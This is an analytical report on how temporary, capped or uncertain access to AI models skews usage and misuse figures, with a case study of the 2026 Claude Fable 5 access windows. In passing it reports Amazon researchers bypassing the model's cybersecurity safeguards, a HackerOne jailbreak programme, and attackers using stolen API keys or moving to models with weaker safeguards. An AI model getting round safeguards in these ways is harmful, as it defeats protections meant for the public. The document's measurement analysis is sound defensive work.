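The light user's 30 extra units could be work that would otherwise never have happened, or work brought forward from later weeks. Only work brought forward leaves a gap afterwards. If 20 of the units came from the following two weeks and access unexpectedly continued, the user's weekly total would fall from 50 to an average of 10 for those two weeks, then return to 20. A company that compared the rush with the week after it would see an 80% fall and might think that users had lost interest, even though neither week reflects ordinary use.

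Shops have the same problem with discounts. People stock up during a promotion and then buy less until they run out. *The Estimation of Pre- and Postpromotion Dips with Store-Level Scanner Data* (2000), by Harald van Heerde, Peter Leeflang and Dick Wittink, estimates from sales of tuna and toilet tissue that the dips before and after a promotion amounted to between 4% and 25% of the extra sales during it. On this estimate, most of the increase didn't come from sales the same store would otherwise have made in nearby weeks. Such dips are hard to see in raw sales figures, so the paper uses a model that allows for effects several weeks before and after a promotion.

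An AI user can stockpile only some kinds of work. A programmer can request code today that a project needs next month, but can't ask questions that haven't come up yet. The dip in use after a window closes should be deeper for planned projects than for everyday questions. Use could also dip before a window opens if people know a stronger model is coming and save difficult tasks for it. The retail percentages don't transfer directly to AI, but a developer has reason to examine some weeks of data on either side of a window before choosing a baseline.

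### When nobody knows whether access will return

Simple arithmetic suggests that a known deadline produces a bigger rush than uncertainty about whether access will end. Say a task is worth 10 to a user, who would have to give up an evening worth 4 to do it tonight. Acting now brings a net 6. Waiting for a convenient day brings the full 10 if access continues and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected value of waiting is 10*p*, where *p* is the chance that the model will still be available. The user should wait if *p* is above 60%. If access is certain to end before that day, *p* is zero and all such users act now, whereas if the end is uncertain, only those who think *p* is below 60% do.

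Uncertainty about when access will end should also change when people rush. A user who knows that access ends on Friday can wait until Thursday, but if it could end at any time, waiting is always risky, and users who expect to lose access soon will start at once. The rush would then be smaller but spread over more of the logs, making it harder to recognise. Long projects also become less attractive, because a half-finished project may be useless if the model disappears. Users may therefore prefer tasks they can finish in one sitting and avoid building their work around the model.

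People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called loss aversion, and this may add to the rush. Their paper *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) estimated from choices between gambles that losses counted about 2.25 times as much. If the user in the example feels a missed chance as a loss of 10 but doesn't feel the evening as a loss, the expected pain of waiting becomes 2.25 × 10 × (1 − *p*). This exceeds the evening's value of 4 unless *p* is above about 82%, so many more people would hurry. But if the user also feels the evening as a loss, both sides grow by the same factor and the threshold returns to 60%. Loss aversion therefore increases the rush only when people count lost access differently from what they give up to use the model.

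Another possible mechanism is reactance. According to the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory, people whose freedom to have something is threatened or removed become motivated to restore that freedom, and they find the thing more attractive. The theory fits a temporary access window better than a waitlist, because the window gives people a model and then removes it, while people the waitlist has never admitted had no access to lose.

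Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, tested a similar change with cookies. They analysed data from 134 female students, each of whom sat in front of a jar holding either two cookies or ten. In some conditions a second experimenter came in and swapped the jar, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. He explained either that his own participants had eaten more or fewer cookies than expected, or that he had mixed up the jars. Each student then tasted a cookie and rated, from 1 for "very much" to 9 for "not at all", how much she would like to eat more. Averaged over groups with different expectations about how many people were still to take part, the ratings were:

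| Supply | Average rating (lower means more wanted) |
|---|---|
| Ten cookies became two because of demand | 2.6 |
| Ten became two by accident | 3.5 |
| Always two | 4.2 |
| Always ten | 5.6 |
| Two became ten by accident | 6.5 |
| Two became ten because of low demand | 7.0 |

Students wanted the cookies more when there were always two than when there were always ten, and more still when they had watched the supply shrink. But scarcity had no significant effect on how good they thought the cookies tasted. If this carried over to AI, a threatened loss would raise demand for a model without improving people's opinion of its answers, so usage counts would be a worse guide than ratings of individual replies. Students also wanted newly plentiful cookies less than cookies that had been plentiful all along (the last two rows), so usage data may be skewed at general release too.

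The experiment can't establish that reactance caused the effect. Worchel and colleagues point out that students who saw the supply fall may have compared two cookies with ten, which would make two seem scarcer without any threat to their freedom. A follow-up with 66 usable participants found the same pattern among those who hadn't guessed the hypothesis, but it was weaker, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The 13 participants who had guessed the hypothesis tended to give ratings that went the other way, and the scarcity effect disappeared when the researchers included them in the analysis.

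Pooled results also point to a small effect. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) reports that Michael Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis, which statistically combined earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value. That correlation accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how people value things, although results differed between studies by far more than chance would explain. Barton and colleagues combined 416 effects from 131 studies of what people said they would buy, and found time limits most effective for products that buyers think hard about. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, by Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, concluded that people are more likely to buy when scarcity comes from excess demand, but found no such increase when time or quantity was limited.

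It is therefore unclear whether a time limit makes people want a product more. Even if it doesn't, ordinary planning is enough to cause a final rush, because someone who likes a model exactly as much as before still has a reason to use it on Thursday if it will be gone on Friday. Reactance, loss aversion and attachment to a particular model could make the rush larger.

### What survives replication

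Psychologists have made the stronger claim that scarcity changes how people think. Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir argued in 2012 that people who have too little of something concentrate on using it well and neglect other things. They gave participants small or large budgets of guesses, shots or seconds in simple games. In one game, modelled on Angry Birds, "poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had fifteen. Poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot. When players could borrow shots at high interest, poor players borrowed a much larger share of their budget and ended up worse off.

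The original experiments were small, and another team failed to replicate one of them. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then reran all five, with about 900 to 1,400 participants in each analysis. Their paper, *An exercise in self-replication*, reports that nine of the 13 original analyses replicated, two showed a much weaker effect in the same direction, and two failed to replicate.

| Claim about scarcity | Original study | Replication |
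|---|---|---|
| People take more care with each unit | 2.31 points per shot for the poor, 1.67 for the rich | 2.42 and 1.91: replicated |
| People borrow too much | Poor borrowed shots worth 24% of their budget, rich 2% | 20% and 3%: replicated |
| People tire mentally and do worse on a later task | Poor scored 45.1, rich 52.9 | 44.1 and 42.0: reversed |
| People neglect useful information about what comes next | Previews of the next question helped only the rich | Same direction, not significant |

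The most important finding for usage data is that poor players took more care. In the replication, they took about 3.3 seconds to aim the first shot of a level, and rich players took about 2.5. Someone with ten messages left may similarly take longer over each prompt, include the relevant files and check the wording. The model would then fail less often than it would with the hurried, vague requests of ordinary use. Shah and colleagues were testing their own theory, but they registered their methods in advance and published the findings that failed to replicate, so their vested interest is less of a concern than usual. A bigger concern is that aiming shots in an online game is very different from a week's work with an AI model.

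The wider literature on scarcity replicated much less well. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, drew 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 work and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. Only four replications were statistically significant. The effects were smaller than the originals in 80% of cases and went in the opposite direction in 30%. In three of the four successful replications, participants thought about a financial constraint and then made a financial or consumer decision. Across the 20 replications, thinking about scarcity had little influence on mental ability, attitudes to products or well-being.

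The audit also had faults. In a 2022 correction, the team withdrew one replication because its materials didn't match the original study's, and ran another. They fixed data errors in two others, which barely changed the estimates, and acknowledged that only 18 of the 20 original effects had been significant. None of these changes involved the four successful replications. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao still objected in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). Lynch, Fernbach and Kan, who had run the study whose replication the team withdrew, published another letter, *Auditing the value of empirical audits* (2023).

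Even if the audit is right and the critics are wrong, its results do little to weaken the quota model. Many of the studies repeated in the audit had people recall a time when they lacked something or look at pictures that suggested scarcity, which tests whether the idea of scarcity affects how people think. A usage cap changes what people can actually do, and the broadband evidence comes from people with real allowances. The audit is a good reason to distrust predictions that capped users will become mentally tired or impulsive, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will drop their least valuable tasks.

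### From broadband and cookies to AI

Existing research on AI limits doesn't address how they change what people do. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025) sorted comments from users' reviews and found three mentions of rate limits, compared with 17 of response time. How often people mention limits may not reflect how much limits changed their work, because someone who saves a strong model for difficult problems may have no reason to complain.

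*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) studied limits on AI coding agents, which carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Enforcing a limit on the text the agents could process reduced their success rate at repairing software by 20 percentage points. Telling them about the limit had no detectable effect beyond that of adding any extra sentence to the prompt. The experiment used small-scale versions of openly available models and could have missed effects of less than about 10 points, so frontier models might respond differently. But if agents don't economise when told about a limit, the person who chooses their jobs has to do it. A cap can also cause failures by stopping an agent partway through a job it would otherwise have finished.

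Experimentation is the hardest behaviour to predict. Under a lasting cap, each experiment uses allowance that could go to work of known value, which should discourage casual trials. But people can use what they learn about the model's strengths for as long as they have access, so some early experiments are still worthwhile. Just before a known end to access, people with spare allowance give up little by experimenting, but they have little time left to use what they learn. They may then try more amusing or extreme requests and put less effort into learning to work with the model.

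The predictions below compare people's behavior under each pressure with their own ordinary use. The prediction that a cap reduces low-value use has the best support, from the broadband studies. Evidence from coupons and vouchers gives some support to the prediction that use rises just before a deadline. The predictions about session length and experimentation are mostly reasoned from the quota model. When a cap and a deadline apply together, only people with allowance left can increase their use.

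| Pressure | Volume | Task difficulty | Session length | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting cap | Lower for heavy users, little change for light ones | Higher under a loose cap, possibly lower under a tight one | Shorter if the cap counts computing; fewer but fuller messages if it counts messages | Lower, apart from early trials that teach the user something lasting |
| Approaching deadline | Higher near the end, then lower for a while if access continues | More varied, with both saved-up projects and trivial leftovers | Probably longer for people finishing projects | More one-off trials, less effort to learn the model |
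| Uncertain return | Somewhat higher from the start, with a smaller final peak | Fewer long projects, more tasks that users can finish at once | Unclear | More quick trials, less building of work around the model |

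## The Claude Fable 5 access windows of June and July 2026

Claude subscribers faced all three pressures within six weeks of Fable 5's release: a usage cap, a series of deadlines, and doubt about whether access would come back. The traffic was useful to Anthropic, which, according to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, wanted a better idea of demand and of its computing capacity before it committed to keeping the model cheap for subscribers. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published daily usage for those weeks, so the public evidence consists of users' accounts, counts from other companies, and a few figures about the model's safeguards.

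### Six weeks of changing terms

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic offered it to subscribers on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans at no extra cost until 22 June. After that they would have to buy usage credits, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). API customers paid those rates from the first day and had no deadline. When Anthropic set the original deadline for subscribers, it also said it aimed to put Fable 5 back into their plans once it had the capacity.

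The first window lasted less than four days. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. A script Willison was running got its last reply from the model shortly before 10 pm.

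The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a cap and a new deadline of 7 July. Hours before that deadline, Anthropic extended it to 12 July. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) linked the extension to users' complaints. On 12 July, Anthropic extended the deadline again to 19 July.

| Period | Subscribers' access to Fable 5 | Announced end |
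|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Included at no extra cost | 22 June |
| 12–30 June | None | Unknown |
| 1–7 July | Up to half of the weekly usage limit | 7 July |
| 8–12 July | The same | 12 July |
| 13–19 July | The same | 19 July |
| From 20 July | Max plans and premium seats: up to half of the weekly limit. Pro plans and standard seats: payment by use | None |

Max costs $100 or $200 a month and Pro costs $20, so the final terms kept Fable 5 for the people who already paid the most. Existing Pro subscribers could claim $100 of free credit, and Team plans could claim the same amount for each standard seat, up to $2,500. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* set the credit to expire on 17 September and let people spend it on any model. The plans are still divided this way, although Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* mentions a new temporary offer of extra Fable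 use after the launch of Fable 5.2.

### What users did before the deadlines

On 18 July, when the final terms were public, Willison wrote in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that "a lot of people were losing sleep" trying to make the most of the model before they lost it. This anecdote about other people includes no number, and he may have been half joking (he called the deadline the "Fablepocalypse"). As a programmer who writes about AI, he also probably hears mostly from other enthusiasts.

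Willison's notes on his own work are better evidence, because he wrote them at the time. Early in July, with a few days of Fable 5 access left, he used it to prepare a new version of his software package sqlite-utils for release, and put the cost of that work at about $149. On 3 July he told Fable 5 to hand coding tasks to cheaper models where it judged them good enough, and found that his allowance shrank more slowly. He was one user, but he timed a valuable project to fit the window and saved Fable 5 for the parts that needed it, as the quota model predicts.

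Handing work to cheaper models would distort the usage records of both Fable 5 and those models. Fable 5's logs would contain a project's planning and review, while the routine coding would appear under Sonnet or Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models. Anyone who studied only Fable 5's traffic would see a harder mix of tasks, even if the user's work had not changed.

Bloggers and news sites also published lists of things to do before the window closed. Global Nerdy's *Happy last “free” day of Claude Fable 5, everybody!* (7 July 2026) recommended finishing work so that another model or a person could take over, and running the same hard task on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to see whether the more expensive model was worth paying for. The blogger also asked Fable 5 for ideas, and it suggested reviewing the scariest codebase, building a product from plan to test, and, as a joke, writing a grocery list.

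That mixture of large projects and trivia resembles what planning theory predicts for the end of a window, but nobody knows how many readers followed the list's advice. Similar lists also appeared earlier. IBTimes UK's *Claude Fable 5 Is Free Until 22 June* (2026) suggested seven things to try when the first window still had almost two weeks to run. In another anecdote, sheets.works' *A live Data Drop*, a small team's log of launch day, records that the second job the team gave Fable 5, before learning much about the model, was to schedule a switch to another one on 22 June.

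The best usage counts come from Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes requests from companies' applications to many AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days in June, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 that customers sent to Opus 4.8. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that after the model came back in July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it.

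The counts support a weaker conclusion than that, because they compare four days with a month. Suppose 100 teams tried Fable 5 in June and all of them returned in July, when 900 others tried it over the course of the month. Nine in ten July users would be new, although nobody had left. If the original 100 were the heaviest users, they might still account for most of the tokens. Vercel doesn't report what share of the June teams came back or how much of July's volume was theirs, so outsiders can't tell whether new teams replaced the June teams or joined them.

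These counts also cannot show a rush before a deadline, because gateway customers pay by the token and had no subscription window to lose. No public count covers use inside the subscriptions on 7, 12 or 19 July. A last-minute surge among subscribers is plausible, and a few personal reports are consistent with it, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how large it was.

### Later paid use

By August, Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic's tools, George Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Analysts and investors told him that the price was too high and that older models could do most of the work. The contrast with the sleepless users of July may not mean that demand disappeared once people had to pay.

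Token buyers and subscribers hardly overlap, though. Hammond's figure comes from Ramp, a payments company that also sells software for tracking how many tokens a business buys. Businesses that bought Fable 5 by the token paid full price throughout July, while subscribers used it at no extra charge. The billing data show weak uptake among those businesses but almost nothing about subscribers.

Even for businesses, Fable 5's share of use depends on which total it is measured against. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Ramp put Fable 5 at 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars. These figures imply that a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models, so the model's share of spending overstates its use. Willison quoted another Ramp breakdown, for July, that put Fable 5 at 8.0% of spending on Anthropic models. The ten models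 in that list add up to only 63%, and he doesn't say what the rest was. If Ramp couldn't assign the rest to a model, Fable 5's share of the assigned spending was 8.0 / 63, or 12.7%. The 8% and 11% figures may therefore describe much the same level of use.

| Data | Measure | Fable 5's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, first month after relaunch | Tokens bought from Anthropic | 6% |
| Ramp, first month after relaunch | Spending on Anthropic models | 11.4% |
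| Ramp's July list, as Willison quotes it | Spending on Anthropic models | 8.0% |
| Vercel, July | Spending on all models through its gateway | 13.2% |

Anthropic took 65.1% of spending on Vercel's gateway, so 13.2% of the total would be about a fifth of the spending on Anthropic's models there, nearly double Ramp's share. Vercel's customers build software products, while Ramp's are a broader set of businesses, though less broad than Hammond's report suggests. Hammond attributes Ramp's figure to data from 70,000 companies, but Ramp says its Fable 5 chart uses only customers of its token-tracking software, which are more likely to be technology firms. Ramp expects true uptake to be lower than the chart shows.

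Billing data do not show which model a subscriber uses, because the monthly fee is the same for all of them. On 16 July Willison described a project that got the Firefox browser running inside another browser. Its makers used an estimated $25,000 worth of Opus and Fable tokens through a Max subscription, so a payments company would see only the subscription fee. A firm could also have moved work from the API to its employees' subscriptions during the window, which would lower Fable 5's billed share while total use of the model rose.

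After 20 July, the free credit hid some of the paid use too. A Pro subscriber's first $100 of Fable 5 cost nothing, though that wouldn't have covered Willison's one software release. The credit expired in September, which gave people another deadline for using it up. Employers' rules also affected usage. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp reported hearing from businesses that had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models. When a manager chooses the default, a frontier model's low share of use is weak evidence of what the staff would have picked.

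Billing data are still the best public evidence on whether businesses will keep paying a premium for Fable 5. They can also show whether Fable 5's share changes from week to week among the same firms at the same price. A capacity planner could use them for the API, but would need Anthropic's own counts for the subscriptions, which is where access was temporary.

### Safeguard triggers and missing businesses

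On launch day, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". When they trigger in Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic attributed the figure to "early data" but didn't say whose. The sessions can't have come from the general public, because Anthropic published the figure as the model came out. They may have come from customers with early access, staff, or a trial of the classifiers on conversations with older models. The early customers whose comments Anthropic published worked mostly on software, finance and office tasks.

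As with the safety flags in Project Glasswing, the rate at which the classifiers trigger depends on the mix of topics, and Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Suppose the classifiers trigger in every session about biology and in 3% of the others. The overall rate is then just under 4% if 1% of sessions concern biology, and 12.7% if 10% do. A rate measured on a test group of programmers and financial analysts could easily be too low for students and nurses.

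Independent testers measured much higher rates on their own mixes of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results come from test questions, many of them about science, so they don't refute Anthropic's figure. But they show that a single trigger rate means little without a description of who was asking and what they asked.

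The classifiers also kept changing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback one Wednesday but got a normal answer within days. Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and Fortune (2026) reported that it reversed this policy soon after launch. Anthropic (2026) revised the model's safety document on 11 June so that requests about building frontier models would openly fall back to Opus instead. The covert limit presumably added nothing to the count of fallbacks, so the same requests could have raised the trigger rate after the change but not before it.

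At the relaunch Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 7 August the company relaxed its biology safeguards, having rewritten the rules that its classifier learns from. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. That drop came from the change to the classifier rather than from safer behaviour by users. Because a trigger rate depends on both the breadth of the classifier and how users behave, an analyst can compare two periods only by running the same version of the classifier on conversations from both.

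The same trigger also produces different records in the apps and the API. In the apps, the conversation continues with an answer from Opus 4.8. In the API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback, and the developer may resend it, which adds to the request count. If an analyst didn't separate out the fallbacks, some of Opus 4.8's mistakes in the app logs would count against Fable 5.

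Anthropic's data retention rule also skews its usage data. The company required 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models, including traffic from businesses whose data was normally deleted at once. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, such as detecting attacks spread over many requests. The rule gives it a fuller record of the customers who accept these terms, but the data leaves out those who stay away. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want to hand over its private questions. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms.

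Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Hammond that the retention rules had held back Fable 5's adoption. Anthropic announced the rules at launch as its own policy, three days before the export order, although Hammond attributes them to the Trump administration. Because of the rules, the early data probably contain too little confidential work from banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic later let eligible customers use Fable 5 without retention until it could offer a system that stores the data with the customer. Some of the missing businesses may therefore appear in Anthropic's usage counts without their conversations appearing in its records.

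### The shifting dates as a natural experiment

Anthropic moved the end of access twice while the model, the price and the cap stayed the same. This created a natural experiment, in which events change people's circumstances roughly as a researcher would have done on purpose, and it could help separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of losing the model. Use normally falls after a window closes both because people have finished their rush and because they now have to pay, but on 8 July they didn't have to pay. If subscribers' use rose on 7 July and dropped on 8 July, the most likely reason would be that they had brought work forward to beat a deadline that then moved.

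That comparison has about one clean day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, after the limited preview, and gave Claude's subscribers a strong alternative. Other changes interfere with longer comparisons:

| Date | Change | What it could do to Fable 5's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Raise flags on ordinary coding compared with June |
| 9 July | General release of GPT-5.6 | Lower use in a way that resembles the dip after a rush |
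| About 12 July | OpenAI temporarily lifts a five-hour usage limit | Draw away the heaviest users |
| 20 July | Claude's raised limits end | Cut heavy users' Fable 5 use even if they want as much as before |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | Move work to a cheaper model just after Pro users start to pay |

Anthropic had raised the weekly limits in Claude Code, its coding tool, by 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* points out that ending this bonus cut regular limits by a third on the same day that Fable 5 became a permanent part of the higher plans. If the normal limit is 100 units, a Max subscriber could spend 75 on Fable 5 before 20 July and 50 afterwards. Usage by a subscriber who always spent the full amount would fall by a third for reasons unrelated to the end of the deadline.

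Subscribers may also have stopped believing the dates. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* reported growing frustration with short, last-minute renewals. Users who had rushed to finish work on 7 July, only to see access extended, had less reason to rush on the 12th. If subscribers did lose trust in the deadlines, each rush should have been smaller than the one before, and the later ones would understate the effect of a deadline that people trust. But the rushes would also shrink if users had finished their saved-up projects the first time, or had moved to GPT-5.6. Daily totals can't distinguish these explanations. Records of individual users could help by showing whether the people who rushed on 7 July came back with new projects or left.

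The most useful comparison is probably between Max and Pro subscribers on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. By then, Max subscribers knew they would keep Fable 5, while Pro subscribers knew they would have to pay for it from Monday. Both groups had the same model, classifiers and competing products, so anything that affected them equally would cancel out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose Pro use rose by 60% from an ordinary weekend and Max use rose by 10%. The deadline would then have raised Pro use by a factor of 1.6 / 1.1, or about 45%, provided that use in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

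However, people chose their own plans instead of being assigned deadlines at random, so usage might have changed differently in each group even without the deadline. Max subscribers were also about to lose their raised limits, which gave them a reason to use more that weekend, while the promise of $100 in credit gave Pro subscribers less reason to hurry. Both would make the estimate too low. An ordinary weekend for the baseline is also hard to find because the model was offline for most of June, 4 and 5 July fell on a US holiday weekend, and 12 July was itself a deadline.

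Only Anthropic could make the calculation, and for its business customers it would have had to plan ahead. It said it would delete retained business traffic after 30 days in almost all cases, so nearly all business conversations from the first window would have been deleted by 12 July, before the last deadline.

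## Why early misuse rates can be too low or too high

A developer's measured misuse rate depends on how many harmful uses took place, how many uses there were in all, and how many of the harmful ones the developer found. Suppose *M* of *N* conversations are harmful, and the developer catches a share *s* of them and wrongly counts a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

measured misuse rate = [*sM* + *f*(*N* − *M*)] / *N*

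Rationed access can change all of these quantities. Vetting lowers *M*, a rush of ordinary users raises *N*, extra staff at launch raise *s*, and a cautious classifier raises *f*. A developer can't tell from the resulting rate alone which of them changed.

### More harm at a lower rate

Suppose a model normally handles 1 million conversations a week, of which 100 are harmful, a rate of 10 per 100,000. The company then announces that access will end on Sunday, and people hurry to finish their work. That week the model handles 3 million conversations, of which 150 are harmful. The misuse rate falls by half, to 5 per 100,000, even though the number of harmful conversations has risen by 50%.

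Counting misuse per user or per token can give yet another rate, depending on who joined the rush and how they used the model. In the hypothetical figures below, either existing users return more often for long projects or newcomers arrive for short trials.

| | Ordinary week | Rush by existing users | Rush by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 250,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Conversations | 1 million | 3 million | 3 million |
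| Tokens | 4 billion | 24 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Per 100,000 conversations | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Per 100,000 users | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Per billion tokens | 25 | 6.25 | 50 |

In one rush, the rate per user rises by half and the rate per token falls by three quarters. In the other, the rate per user halves and the rate per token doubles. All of these figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A manager staffing a review team needs the 150. Someone estimating how likely a new customer is to misuse the model needs the rate per user, if the company can count users.

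A misuse rate can depend heavily on what is counted, because one attacker may hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes several campaigns of illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. The largest came from operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it between May and July 2026, and at its peak more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The campaign is one case of misuse if the unit is the operation, several thousand if it is the account, and more than 151 million if it is the exchange. A rate per conversation that included the campaign would be a poor measure of misuse by other users.

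### Attackers who stay away or come late

A vetted preview like GPT-5.6's keeps out most people who intend harm. An open access window lets them in, but they may still wait, because an attacker whose method works on an older model has little reason to switch to a new model with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic describes two cases of this kind. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's biology classifiers would have blocked the same exchanges on its stronger models.

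In both cases the safeguards kept misuse off Anthropic's stronger models, but some of it moved elsewhere. That misuse could return when the developer retires the older models, so a new model's misuse rate may be lower in its first weeks than its ordinary rate, even if the safeguards never change. A single company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in an operation.

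Some attackers use stolen credentials, so their requests are recorded under another customer's name. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers. The hacktivist's software rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. If this happened in a trusted access programme, the harmful requests would appear in the records of a vetted organisation, where the developer's staff would probably be least likely to look for them.

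Rationing may attract attackers as well. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. It is one case, but it suggests that a vetted preview may face fewer but more determined attackers.

### Curiosity and closer watching at launch

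A launch also attracts people who want to see whether they can break the safeguards, which raises the early misuse rate. The oldest evidence for this comes from GPT-2, though it covers discussion of misuse rather than misuse itself. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2 after its announcement in February 2019, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the early interest to media attention. The public had only the small February version throughout that period, so a change in the model can't explain the decline.

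Developers now invite some of this probing. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. Someone who submits one working jailbreak may have made hundreds of failed attempts first, and a classifier cannot detect that they were meant to help. Public contests to break a model should add flagged traffic in the same way. No public figures seem to separate this testing from other flagged traffic, so we don't know how much it adds to a launch-week misuse rate.

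Companies also watch new models more closely. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff between teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. If a team that used to find 40 of every 100 harmful conversations now finds 60, the measured rate rises by half even though users' behavior hasn't changed. The rate will fall again if the reassigned staff return to their old jobs.

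The same uncertainty affects longer trends. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also report that attackers increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already broken into. That change is harder to explain by better detection alone, but the sample contains only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, and investigators may have become better at recording it.

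### Looking for the misuse one expects

A misuse count depends heavily on where the developer looks, as OpenAI's early history shows. In the GPT-2 study, Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. OpenAI monitored public forums, where it could learn something about the first two groups but almost nothing about the third. It found no direct misuse, and the people discussing misuse mostly lacked the skill to carry out a serious attack. OpenAI cited this "minimal evidence of misuse" among its reasons for publishing the larger versions.

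OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, which was reasonable evidence that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had feared. But this was very weak evidence about governments, and OpenAI knew that several had experimented with language models. OpenAI also had no usage logs for GPT-2, so it couldn't have calculated a misuse rate from any cases it found.

OpenAI had GPT-3's usage logs, but its detection system was still designed around the misuse it expected. It first aimed its guidelines and detection at misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, at malware. It broadened both after unexpected spam and abusive roleplay appeared. OpenAI also admits that it took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

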